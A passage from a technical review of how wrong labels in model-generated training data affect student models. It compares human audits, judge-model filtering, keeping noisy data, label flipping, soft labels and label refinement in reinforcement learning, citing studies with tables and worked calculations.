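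The nearest substitute for a direct test of human review is a comparison with Z-Aug, a set that another team generated and filtered automatically. Adding Z-Aug to MultiNLI raised accuracy to 80.5% on HANS and 33.4% on Adversarial NLI. Adding *WANLI* instead raised it to 82.0% and 36.8%, but the two sets differ in much more than human review, so this is only weak evidence that the review helped.

### Labelling a tenth of the data

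A team can also have people label a small part of the data and train a model to label the rest. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* with 1,000 edits of sentences from film reviews, of which people labelled 100. They used those 100 to train a "pairwise" classifier, which predicts the new label from the original sentence, its label and the edited sentence. The classifier can therefore learn what an edit does, for example that turning "great" into "supposed to be great" cancels the praise, without judging the new sentence from scratch. The best version of the method also generated new edits of the kinds the classifier was least sure about.

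They tested the resulting students on held-out edits from the same generator. The figures below are plain means of the error rates for eight types of edit.

| Edits used to train the student | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2% |
| 100 with human labels | 5.0% |
| The same, plus 900 with the original label (reversed for negations) | 7.3% |
| The same, plus 900 labelled by the existing sentiment classifier | 6.9% |
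| Best pairwise method, with 100 human labels | 1.9% |

A hundred edits with human labels produced most of the improvement. Adding 900 more with guessed labels made the student worse, which is strong evidence that labels matter on this kind of test. The result in the last row is due partly to better-chosen edits and not only to the pairwise labels. On Amazon reviews, where the results separate the two effects, the error rate was 20.0% without any edits, 21.5% with the original labels, 17.2% with pairwise labels, and 12.9% when the method also chose its edits.

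Human labels for all 1,000 edits did not clearly improve results further. That is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but both tasks in the study had only two labels. With three, the pairwise classifier would also have to tell a contradiction from a neutral pair, which GPT-3 had trouble doing. The researchers did not check how accurate its labels were, so a team that copies the method should have people read some of them.

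### Auditing a sample

The cheapest design is an audit, in which people read a random sample to estimate the noise rate and leave the rest alone. The students' check of MMLU questions works as an example. They found 3 changed answers in 200, which is 1.5%. With so few errors, the usual "plus or minus" formula gives a lower limit below zero, so it is better to use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

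Here p is the observed rate of 0.015, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is about 0.5% to 4.3%, or about 400 to 3,200 wrong labels in a data set of 75,000 examples.

This may still be precise enough for a decision. If the number of edits is fixed, the filter in the earlier worked example becomes worthwhile at about 4.6% noise. The whole interval for MMLU lies below that point, so the team could skip the filter. For CommonsenseQA, 18 changed answers in 200 give an interval from 5.8% to 13.8%, so the filter would be worth using. Both conclusions assume random errors, which the readers can test during an audit by noting what kind of edit each error came from. Rare kinds need separate samples, since a kind that makes up 1% of the data will appear only about twice in 200 examples.

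Audits should also include some unedited originals. Dyrmishi's readers disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the originals they saw, so one such reader auditing a set of edits would report about 11% noise even if every label were correct.

### When the readers are wrong

The obvious objection to human validation is that people make mistakes too, as this last figure suggests. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their workers, all of whom had passed a training round, on 100 ordinary examples from each task. On sentiment, individual workers matched the recorded label 89.2% of the time, and a majority vote matched it 95.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, the rates were 80.4% and 85.0%.

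If a generator mislabels 10% of its sentiment edits, having one such worker relabel them all would leave about 11% wrong. A majority vote would cut the noise to about 5% but cost several times as much. As generators improve, a single hurried reader becomes more likely to add errors. Some of the mismatches are probably errors in the recorded labels, though, and models can help find those.

Other mismatches come from ambiguity rather than error. Liu and colleagues had two members of their team separately label 80 pairs on which their two workers had disagreed, and the two researchers agreed with each other only 49% of the time. In one pair, the premise is that violent crime has dropped "by almost half" and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment and the other contradiction, and both readings are defensible. The team decided that a third opinion would rarely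 settle such cases.

On pairs that neither worker revised, the two workers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Given how common each label is in *WANLI*, this implies that they disagreed on about a quarter of those pairs, so the final label for roughly a quarter of the data set was picked at random from their two. This weakens the claim that human validation supplies the correct label, since competent readers disagree on these pairs. But a judge model that picks one label with high confidence does not solve the problem either. Keeping both labels would at least record that readers differ, which is information only people can supply.

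A newer worry is that workers may pass the task to a chatbot. They are paid by the item, which rewards speed, and the median earnings on *WANLI* imply that they spent about 19 seconds on each pair. The resulting label looks human but has a model's errors, perhaps those of the same model that wrote the edit. Screening questions would not catch this, because a good model passes them. Workers labelled both *Adversarial GLUE* and *WANLI* before ChatGPT existed, so their results may be better evidence about human readers than a similar crowdsourced study would be today.

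### People at the end of the pipeline

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) combines model filtering with human review to build a benchmark for "decision models", which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score without writing any text. The team started with 10,093 edits of 1,332 items. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered the edited item without seeing the reference answer, and an edit passed only if both gave that answer. The team then favoured edits that fooled several decision models. Next, GPT-5 compared each remaining text edit with its original and rejected any that changed a fact or a condition, even if the answer stayed the same. People made the final decision on every text edit. The final set has 141 edits, including some of numerical sensor readings, which went through only the answer check.

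The label check greatly reduced the measured success rate of the attacks. Before the check, at least one edit appeared to fool Jev, the model the team had used to construct the attacks, on 69.7% of the items Jev had first answered correctly. Counting only edits that passed the check, the rate was 36.6%. For the five other models in this comparison, it fell from 39–52% to 13–23%.

The true rates probably lie between the unchecked and checked figures. The unchecked figures include edits that changed the correct answer, while the checked ones leave out edits that also fooled a judge model, even if a person would have found them clear. People read only the edits that both judges had accepted, so they could catch wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections. Having people read a sample of the rejected edits would show how many good ones the judges had discarded.

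Lan and colleagues were building a test set, where full human review is easiest to justify. If a test item has a wrong label, every model that answers it correctly loses a point. The set is also small enough that one person, working at the pace of *WANLI*'s workers, could read all 141 edits in under an hour. Reading 100,000 training examples twice at that pace would take more than a thousand hours.

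## The case for keeping noisy data

Human checking is slow, and a judge model rejects good examples along with bad ones. Some research groups have therefore concluded that it is better to keep nearly everything. They argue that a pretrained student model tolerates many wrong examples, and that filtering shrinks the dataset and often removes the hard or unusual examples. Their argument applies to wrong labels and answers, not to corrupted input text, which can even help a student.

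The strongest evidence for keeping noisy data comes from studies of model-written solutions to maths and programming problems, not from perturbations. In these studies, the generator writes out its working before it answers, and the student model learns to reproduce the whole text. A perturbation usually comes with only a label, so how far the evidence applies to perturbations depends on how much the working helps the student tolerate noise.

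### Filters against random selection

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such training data. An earlier version of their data set excluded solutions with wrong answers, and they tested whether this step was worth keeping. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote 63,200 answers in each of three subjects, 16 per question. For each filter, the team drew 31,600 of the answers it accepted and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on 31,600 randomly chosen answers and, separately, on all 63,200.

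The table gives average scores on tests in the same subject as the training data. Two of the filters used GPT-4o mini, one to judge whether each answer was correct and the other to pick out the answers that agreed with the most common one. A third filter kept the eight longest answers to each question.

| Training data | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 answers | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |
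| 31,600 at random | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| 31,600 judged correct | 61.4 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| 31,600 with the majority answer | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| 31,600 longest | 63.9 | 26.9 | 48.8 |

No filter clearly beat the full set in any subject. Filtering did best in code, where keeping only answers with a marked block of Python scored 27.8, which was 0.4 above the full set but within the margin of error. But the full set was twice as large as the others, so this comparison mixes the effects of filtering and volume. In the first two rows, which differ only in volume, doubling the data added 0.8 points in maths, 2.3 in code and 3.1 in science.

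Comparing sets of the same size isolates the effect of filtering, which differs by subject. In maths, all seven filters did worse than random selection. Most of these gaps could be due to chance, but the two filters that aimed at correctness had the largest gaps, each more than twice its standard error. In code, seven of the eight filters did better than random selection, although the gain from judging correctness was only 0.4 points. In science, none did better. These results support keeping all the data when the alternative is to discard half of it, but they don't show that wrong answers are harmless.

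The design also put filters at a disadvantage. Even if a filter accepted 50,000 answers, Guha and colleagues trained on only 31,600 of them, whereas a team using the filter in practice would keep them all. GPT-4o mini is also weaker at these problems than DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge that is stronger than the generator.

The team stopped filtering answers for its final set of 1.2 million examples but kept selecting questions. Choosing the maths questions that drew the longest responses from GPT-4.1 mini raised the maths score to 66.0, from 56.6 with random questions. Long responses are a rough sign of difficulty, so hard questions may matter more to a student than correct answers do. For code questions, no selection method clearly beat random choice on the code tests.

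### Wrong answers to hard problems

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia found a more surprising result in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They tested 445,618 Python solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for competition problems, using unit tests, which check a program's output on known inputs. About a third passed. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-14B on all the solutions, on the ones that passed, and on an equal number that failed. The scores are the percentages of new problems that each fine-tuned model solved on its first attempt.

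| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, the student model trained on failed programs scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on working programs. The two training sets were the same size, so a loss of data volume can't explain the gap. On CodeContests, the gap nearly disappeared.

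Ahmad and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the incorrect solutions belonged to harder problems. Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The correct set contains 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the incorrect set contains 100 easy problems and 900 hard ones. A student trained on the correct set sees few hard problems. If it does worse on a difficult test than a student trained on the incorrect set, the cause could be the missing hard problems, and the errors may still have done the other student some harm.

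The experiment shows that even an exact check can make a data set worse by changing which problems are in it. A team can avoid some of this by generating more solutions to the hard problems until enough of them pass. The experiment doesn't show that wrong solutions teach better than right ones. Testing that would take a right and a wrong solution to each problem, with one student trained on each set.

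A smaller study, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025), kept the questions fixed and had three commercial models each answer 1,000 school maths questions and 1,000 algebra questions. Between 82.5% and 95.6% of the answers were correct. Two student models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, were trained on all the answers, on only the correct ones, or on a full set in which correct solutions, reworded by a model, replaced the wrong ones.

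Removing the wrong answers lowered the student's accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons, raised it in three and made no difference in one, with an average loss of about half a point. Replacing the wrong answers raised accuracy in six of twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of 0.1 points. No change was much larger than two points in either direction.

Since the replacements kept every question in the set, differences in difficulty can't have masked a benefit from correct answers. But the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because elsewhere in the same study, Mistral trained on one model's answers scored between 58.1% and 61.2% on the school maths test, depending on the random seed. At most 17.5% of the answers were wrong, so the result can't be extended to data as noisy as the Nvidia set.

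### A replication with a grading problem

A third group, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), found an advantage for wrong answers in *Learning from Mistakes*. They trained five student models on either correct or incorrect worked solutions from Qwen3-8B, in equal numbers. When the training problems were mathematical, most students got similar maths scores from both kinds of data. On general reasoning tests, all five scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on incorrect solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 66.2 after incorrect solutions, 51.4 after correct ones and 65.6 after a mixture of both.

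Gaps this large would be strong evidence for keeping everything if the solutions marked incorrect really were incorrect. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths cases under "Evaluation System", a name that suggests the grading was at fault rather than the reasoning. If so, about 71% of the "wrong" maths solutions may have been right, and filtering them out would have removed good data.

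The same team repeated the experiment with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where only 23% of the errors fell into that category, and the advantage of incorrect solutions was much smaller. On maths, now the unfamiliar subject, training on incorrect solutions gave accuracy 3 to 4 points higher for three students and lower by a point or less for the other two. On general reasoning, the subject of the training data, correct solutions were better for four of the five students, by 2 to 5 points. Training on incorrect solutions therefore seems to trade some in-distribution accuracy for out-of-distribution accuracy rather than improve both. The researchers balanced the number of solutions and capped their length, but neither step balances difficulty, so the confound in the Nvidia experiment may be present here too.

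### Errors that spread

A student may tolerate so many wrong solutions because a solution with a mistake in it is still mostly right. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, tested this with arithmetic, where a program can write out every step and insert errors of a chosen kind. Static noise is a local error that later steps do not inherit, while dynamic noise is an error that the rest of the calculation carries forward. The example below shows 47 + 38 with the same error, 25 in place of 15, under each kind of noise.

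| Step | Correct | Static noise | Dynamic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the units | 7 + 8 = 15 | 7 + 8 = 25 | 7 + 8 = 25 |
| Write and carry | write 5, carry 1 | write 5, carry 1 | write 5, carry 2 |
| Add the tens | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 |
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 95 |

They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small model from 2023, on 20,000 worked examples for each task. Static noise had almost no effect on addition. The student learned to add perfectly even when every example was noisy and 70% of the digits in the working were corrupted, and it failed only when that figure reached about 90%. Dynamic noise did far more damage. When the program altered more than half of the new values as it calculated, accuracy collapsed on every task, and on finding the median of a list, accuracy began to suffer at about 30%.

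Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a student can look past a local error to earlier, correct steps. In the static column, the student can still work out the correct carry from the 7 and the 8, whereas in the dynamic column the later steps are all consistent with the mistake.

Digit frequencies may also explain part of the result. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one less than 8% of the time, so the right digit remains the best guess. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, and the data no longer show which one is right. In this respect, static noise is a mild, random kind of error, like the one in the classical rule for label noise.

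Havrilla and Iyer therefore advise removing examples with a lot of dynamic noise and worrying less about the rest. This partly supports filtering, because an error that spreads will usually reach the final answer, where a check can catch it. The advice is also somewhat at odds with the Nvidia result, since a program that fails its tests contains an error that reached the output. Perhaps most of those programs were nearly right and failed on a few unusual inputs. The arithmetic experiments used error rates far higher than a good generator would produce, and Havrilla and Iyer expect noise to harm larger student models less.

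### What a correctness check lets through

A correct answer can also come with working that is bad to learn from. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes two programs that remove duplicates from a list. Both pass their tests, so a correctness filter accepts both, but one is 114 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the other is 6,945 because unrelated code for Android phones follows the answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled work by Lee and colleagues in which a model wrote its reasoning after seeing the answer. Training on such reasoning could harm a student model even when the final answer was right.

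Filtering solutions by their reasoning can work better than filtering them for correctness. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing solutions that often branched off into new approaches raised the average score on five benchmarks by 3.6%. This contradicts the broad claim that filtering model-written solutions doesn't help, but not the narrower claim about filtering for correctness. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method that still discards wrong solutions first, then chooses among the correct ones by how easily the student model could have produced them.

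### From worked solutions to labels

When a perturbation is mislabeled, the student's entire training target is wrong, because the label is all it has to predict. This happens, for example, when an edit fails to turn a positive review negative but the review is labeled negative anyway. By contrast, a 40-step solution that goes wrong at step 35 still gives the student 34 correct steps to learn from.

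The arithmetic experiments included a similar condition, in which Havrilla and Iyer trained students on the answers alone, without the working. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of noisy examples rose, and reached zero when all were noisy. The students' tolerance of noise on addition therefore depended heavily on the working.

Two earlier results fit this pattern. Guessed labels worsened Balashankar and colleagues' sentiment classifier, and a little added noise removed much of the gain from *HEAPA*, which scored only final answers. *C-ing Clearly* fits less well, because its student model learned from full written reports and still gained clearly from filtering with one of the two prompts. A report that overlooks a security flaw may be wrong throughout, which would make it more like dynamic noise than a local slip.

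The problem of difficulty probably applies to perturbations too. Any filter thins out the kinds of edit that the generator most often gets wrong, and a judge model will also make mistakes that unit tests would not. In *DISCO*, where edits from contradiction to neutral often failed, an accurate second filter would leave the data short of neutral examples. The team could correct this by generating more of them, which would take fewer resources than training on the errors and hoping that the student ignores them.

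For data with only labels, whether to keep everything depends mainly on the noise rate. Keeping everything is reasonable when an audit puts the noise rate below the break-even point for filtering. The *DISCO* counterfactuals have a noise rate well above that point, and the results on maths and code give little reason to leave their errors in.

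## The case for correcting or reweighting labels

When a counterfactual fails, often only its label is wrong. The text may still be a good training example, and in a two-label task, if the recorded label is wrong, the other one is right. Deleting the example discards that information, but keeping it unchanged trains the student model on an error. Several research groups therefore change the label or how much the example counts in training.

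### One failed edit, four treatments

The edit to the sports-film review changed "worst" to "wildest" but left in the three-star rating. The edited review is labeled positive in the dataset. Suppose a judge gives "negative" a probability of 0.9.

A team that flips labels sets a confidence threshold and replaces the recorded label wherever the judge assigns a different one with at least that confidence. The review's wrong label changes to negative at a threshold of 0.8 but stays in place at 0.95.

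Soft labels need no threshold. The student trains towards the judge's probabilities by minimising

−0.9 log p(negative) − 0.1 log p(positive),

which is lowest when the student also gives "negative" a probability of 0.9. If the judge is unsure, the student learns to be unsure too.

Gradient weighting uses a small set of trusted examples instead of a judge. The method checks whether each training example pushes the student's parameters in the same direction as the trusted examples do. Suppose the student has one weight for "wildest" and one for "three stars", both at zero. The failed edit, with its positive label, pushes both up equally, in the direction (0.5, 0.5). The trusted reviews push the first up a little and the second down, in the direction (0.1, −0.4). Multiplying the matching parts and adding the products gives 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. The result is negative, so training on the edit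 would make the student worse on the trusted reviews, and the edit gets no weight. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) describes a version that recomputes the example weights at every training step.

| Treatment | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Flipping, threshold 0.8 | The review as negative |
| Soft label | The review as 90% negative, 10% positive |
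| Gradient weighting | The review as positive, with weight 0 at this step |

### When flipping beats deletion

Deleting a correctly labeled example by mistake only loses that example, but flipping its label also adds an error to the data, so flipping needs a more precise judge than deleting does.

In the earlier filter example, with 20% noise, the judge flagged 2,300 of 10,000 edits, 1,500 with wrong labels and 800 with right ones. Deleting them left data worth about 5,830 clean examples. Flipping their labels instead would leave 8,700 right labels and 1,300 wrong ones, worth (8,700 − 1,300)² / 10,000, or about 5,480. Flipping is worse here even though 65% of the flips are correct. With the same number of flags, it would be better than deletion only if more than about 70% of the flagged labels were wrong. The best choice is to flip the labels but give them about a third of the normal weight,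 which yields about 6,040, slightly more than deletion.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested both treatments on four human-labelled datasets. The task was to decide whether a text is factually consistent with a source. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, the text says "She is the nominee in 2016", and the recorded label is "inconsistent". GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each answered four versions of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the probabilities.

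The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the recorded labels, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers judged the disputed examples without seeing either label, and concluded that 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels were wrong. These rates imply that the models were right in only about 46% of the disputes, so flipping every disputed label would have increased the number of errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two thirds of the disputes.

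The team then fine-tuned students after deleting or flipping the labels that the models disputed with high confidence. As a control, they deleted or flipped as many labels at random. At high thresholds both methods beat the original data, by up to 4%, and flipping beat deletion. Random changes did not help, and random flipping did worse than random deletion. Each dataset had at most 840 examples for training and validation, so keeping examples was unusually valuable. The test may also favour the models a little, because the experts rechecked only the labels that the models disputed.

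Flipping cannot repair a bad text, however. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, studied preference data, where each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Six reward models, which score responses, voted on every label. Yeh and Li deleted or flipped the labels that a majority rejected, and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. A separate reward model scored its responses:

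| Dataset | No cleaning | Deletion | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Both columns use the same votes, so only the treatment differs. Deletion did better every time, and flipping did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. The individual scores are probably quite noisy, though, since deleting only the labels that all six models rejected cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, which is hard to explain by label quality. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 examples, they found that some labels were correct and that many prompts were poor, such as bare greetings and vague questions, with no good response to choose. Perturbation data contain similar cases. The Randy Johnson story fits neither "sport" nor "business" well, so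 deleting it is safer than flipping its label.

A team that wants to flip flagged labels should compare the result with deleting those examples, because deletion is a strong baseline. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that deleting flagged labels and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points.

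Relabelling has a better record in training data for search engines, where a common error is to mark a relevant passage as irrelevant. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used a cascade of language models to find and relabel such passages. This raised the search models' ranking scores by 0.7–1.4 points on one standard collection of tests, and by 1.7–1.8 on another that they had not been trained for. The judge's quality matters here too, and a large number of corrections can be a sign of a bad judge. *ARHN* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 passages per query and the larger Qwen3-32B only 1.6, and attributes the difference to mistakes by the smaller model.

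### Soft labels

*On-the-fly Denoising for Data Augmentation in Natural Language Understanding* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of soft labels on edited text. Large language models did not yet write most such edits, and the paper used a program that randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words. In one news story, about a low-priced PC for low-income households, the program added "cheap" and repeated "income", which made it look partly like a business story. A soft label can record this by assigning some of the probability to the business category.

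Their method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the unedited examples, whose labels are more reliable. It has the same architecture as the student, so it is not a stronger model.
2. Have the teacher assign probabilities to every edit.
3. Train the student on the originals with their recorded labels, and on the edits with the teacher's probabilities.
4. Run each example through the student twice, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and penalise any difference between the two predictions. Predictions on mislabelled examples tend to be unstable, so this consistency term makes errors harder to memorise.

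The students were BERT models given only small samples of original data. The table shows unweighted means of their F1 scores over five tasks, with two sample sizes each.

| Training data or method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 67.6 |
| Originals and all edits | 68.6 |
| Best of three filters | 69.2 |
| Soft labels only | 69.5 |
| Consistency term only | 69.5 |
| Both | 70.4 |

The full method used three edits of each original and beat all three filters in nine of the ten settings, though the filters could choose from 50. But soft labels alone beat the best filter by only 0.3 points. The consistency term alone did equally well without correcting any labels, and Fang and colleagues did not try adding it to a filter. Their results on a commonsense quiz are better evidence for soft labels. The generated questions in that test had already passed a filter, and soft labels still raised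 accuracy from 77.4% to 78.4%, compared with 77.6% for the consistency term alone.

They also flipped up to half of the edits' labels at random in one task. The filters lost 1.5 to 2.9 points, while the new method lost nothing because its student never uses the edits' recorded labels. Ignoring those labels would be a serious drawback for counterfactuals, where the intended label carries information because the text was generated to fit it. A teacher trained only on the originals may wrongly label a successful edit of a horror review as negative because it contains the word "horror".

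*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that blends a model's predictions with the recorded labels. The method also estimates how often each true label is recorded as each wrong one, and builds those rates into the training loss. This adjustment to the loss should suit data like *DISCO*'s, where errors are more common under some labels than others, but it would not help with errors that depend on the wording.

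### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

*HEAPA* is used with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several answers to each problem and gets a reward for each one that matches the recorded answer. The usual algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the recorded answer is wrong, and two of the student's eight answers match it while four are correct. The two matching answers score +1.73 and the other six, including all the correct ones, score −0.58, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. If no answer matches, all eight score zero and the student learns nothing from the problem.

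Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of wrong label active and the second inactive. They noticed that early in training, students improve almost as fast on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, because what they learn from the good labels carries over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, therefore starts by training on the recorded answers for about five passes through the data, and tracks the student's most common answer to each problem. It then replaces a recorded answer with that majority answer if the majority's share has been rising and the same answer has usually been the majority in earlier passes.

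The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 800 maths problems with 10% to 90% of the answers deliberately wrong. The table shows average accuracy with active noise. The out-of-distribution tests cover science and general knowledge.

| Noise | Maths, noisy labels | Maths, refined labels | Out-of-distribution, noisy labels | Out-of-distribution, refined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
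| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 53.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 37.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 25.1 | 25.8 | 26.5 |

Refinement helped at every noise rate, though at 90% the student ended up about where it had started, at 24.8 and 27.7. With inactive noise at 50%, refinement raised maths accuracy from 36.1 to 44.9. At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. In the same setting, a common filter that keeps the examples with the lowest loss cut maths accuracy to 18.1, because low loss here often means that all the student's answers got the same reward.

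The out-of-distribution results are less clear. At 50% active noise, a method that ignored the recorded answers and rewarded agreement with the majority scored 57.7, compared with 53.9 for refinement, although it did worse in maths. When the number of problems rose from 800 to 4,000, refinement's out-of-distribution gain under active noise fell from 4.8 points to 0.4.

The method also depends on the student's majority answer being right. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers share the same mistake and 10 are correct. A majority vote rewards the mistake, which makes it more common in the next round. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model trained on its own majority answers ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

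Training on wrong majority answers does not always lead to collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that after 20 steps of training on majority answers, 13 of 66 wrong majorities on unseen problems had become right, and only 3 of 68 right ones had become wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy first rose and then collapsed, and the length of training may explain some of the difference between the two results. Leaving out the wrong majority answers prevented the collapse, so when a student labels its own data, deleting doubtful labels can be safer than replacing them. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a more cautious way to replace labels, in which a new answer must pass reliability thresholds and beat the recorded one by a set margin.

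Adjusting for noise without replacing labels has done worse. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested five modified algorithms on maths data in which 50% of the answers were wrong. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all were 3.1–7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained on clean data. One corrects the rewards using the noise rate, and it failed even when given the true rate. It assumes that errors are random, but the errors in this data depended on the question. Zhu and Kang did not test Online Label Refinement.

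Their other experiment supports correction, at least when people do it. They checked 600 examples of questions paired with database queries, and found and fixed errors in 372 of them. Accuracy was 5.7–12.1% higher after training on the corrected set than on the original. They did not try deleting the 372 faulty examples, which would have left only 228.

### Whose data sets the weights

*Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a very small set of real examples to weight model-written ones, and reports better text classifiers than with ordinary training. FROST, from *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026), uses the gradient comparison, with a running average of gradients from the real training data as its reference. But it only keeps or drops examples, so its weights are always 1 or 0.

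FROST first compares each batch's average score with those of recent batches. It keeps a batch whole if the average is in a moderate range, and otherwise drops individual examples with unusual scores, including very high ones. In one test, the highest-scoring batches gave faster progress at first, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches in the middle range.

FROST's gains are modest, but random deletion did not reproduce them. On a task of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 57.1% with real data only and 64.8% with all the synthetic data added. It rose to 65.7% when FROST dropped a fifth of the synthetic data, but fell to 64.1% when the same share was dropped at random. On image classification, FROST improved on the full synthetic set by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The clearest case was an advertising system whose synthetic labels were guesses about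 which ad had led to a purchase. Compared with using real data alone, adding all the synthetic labels raised prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only those left after FROST dropped 36% lowered it by 0.096%. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how many synthetic labels were wrong, so it is unclear whether FROST removed errors or correct examples that were unlike the real data.

That difference matters for perturbations. Suppose that "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews in the trusted set. Those reviews lower the student's weight for the word. A correct counterfactual, such as a positive review that still contains "horror", raises it. The method may therefore give such edits little or no weight in training, even though the team generated them to break the shortcut. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* assumes that the trusted set is unbiased as well as correctly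 labelled. A team using perturbation data would need to include human-checked counterfactuals in that set to come closer to meeting this assumption.

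## Whether label noise harms robustness more than ordinary accuracy

If wrong labels mainly damage out-of-distribution accuracy, a team that tests its student model only on data like the training set will see little harm and may conclude that it can keep all the data. Such a test is enough to choose between filtering and keeping the data if wrong labels damage in-distribution accuracy just as much. Much of the case for keeping noisy data depends on which is true, because Guha and colleagues compared their filters on tests in the same subject as the training data.

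Earlier results on maths problems are mixed. Uncorrected wrong answers reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' student models more outside maths than in it, but Tian and colleagues' student models often did better in unfamiliar subjects after training on solutions marked wrong. Neither group used perturbation data.

### Memorised errors

Models that do better on ordinary test data usually also do better on shifted data, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels can reverse this pattern.

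Suppose a scathing review is labelled positive in the training data. A large model that trains until it fits every label can't fit this one using the words that express the opinion, because they indicate a negative review. It has to use something else in the text, perhaps an actor's name or an unusual phrase. As it memorises more of these errors, it puts more weight on irrelevant features.

An ordinary test can easily miss small weights on irrelevant features. Suppose a model gives a positive review a score of 1 for its opinion words, but also gives each of 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. If the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their effects mostly cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, which is far too small to overturn a score of 1. But if new data shift every feature by 0.6 in the direction that lowers the score,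 the score falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the model calls the review negative.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the shift changes only irrelevant features, and changes each one independently. The theorem has three conditions:

- The classifier gives every irrelevant feature that it uses at least some minimum weight, and none more than some maximum.
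- On average, the shift moves those features against their weights.
- The classifier's scores for the examples it calls positive are low enough for the shift to overturn.

The shift then turns a positive prediction negative with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)).

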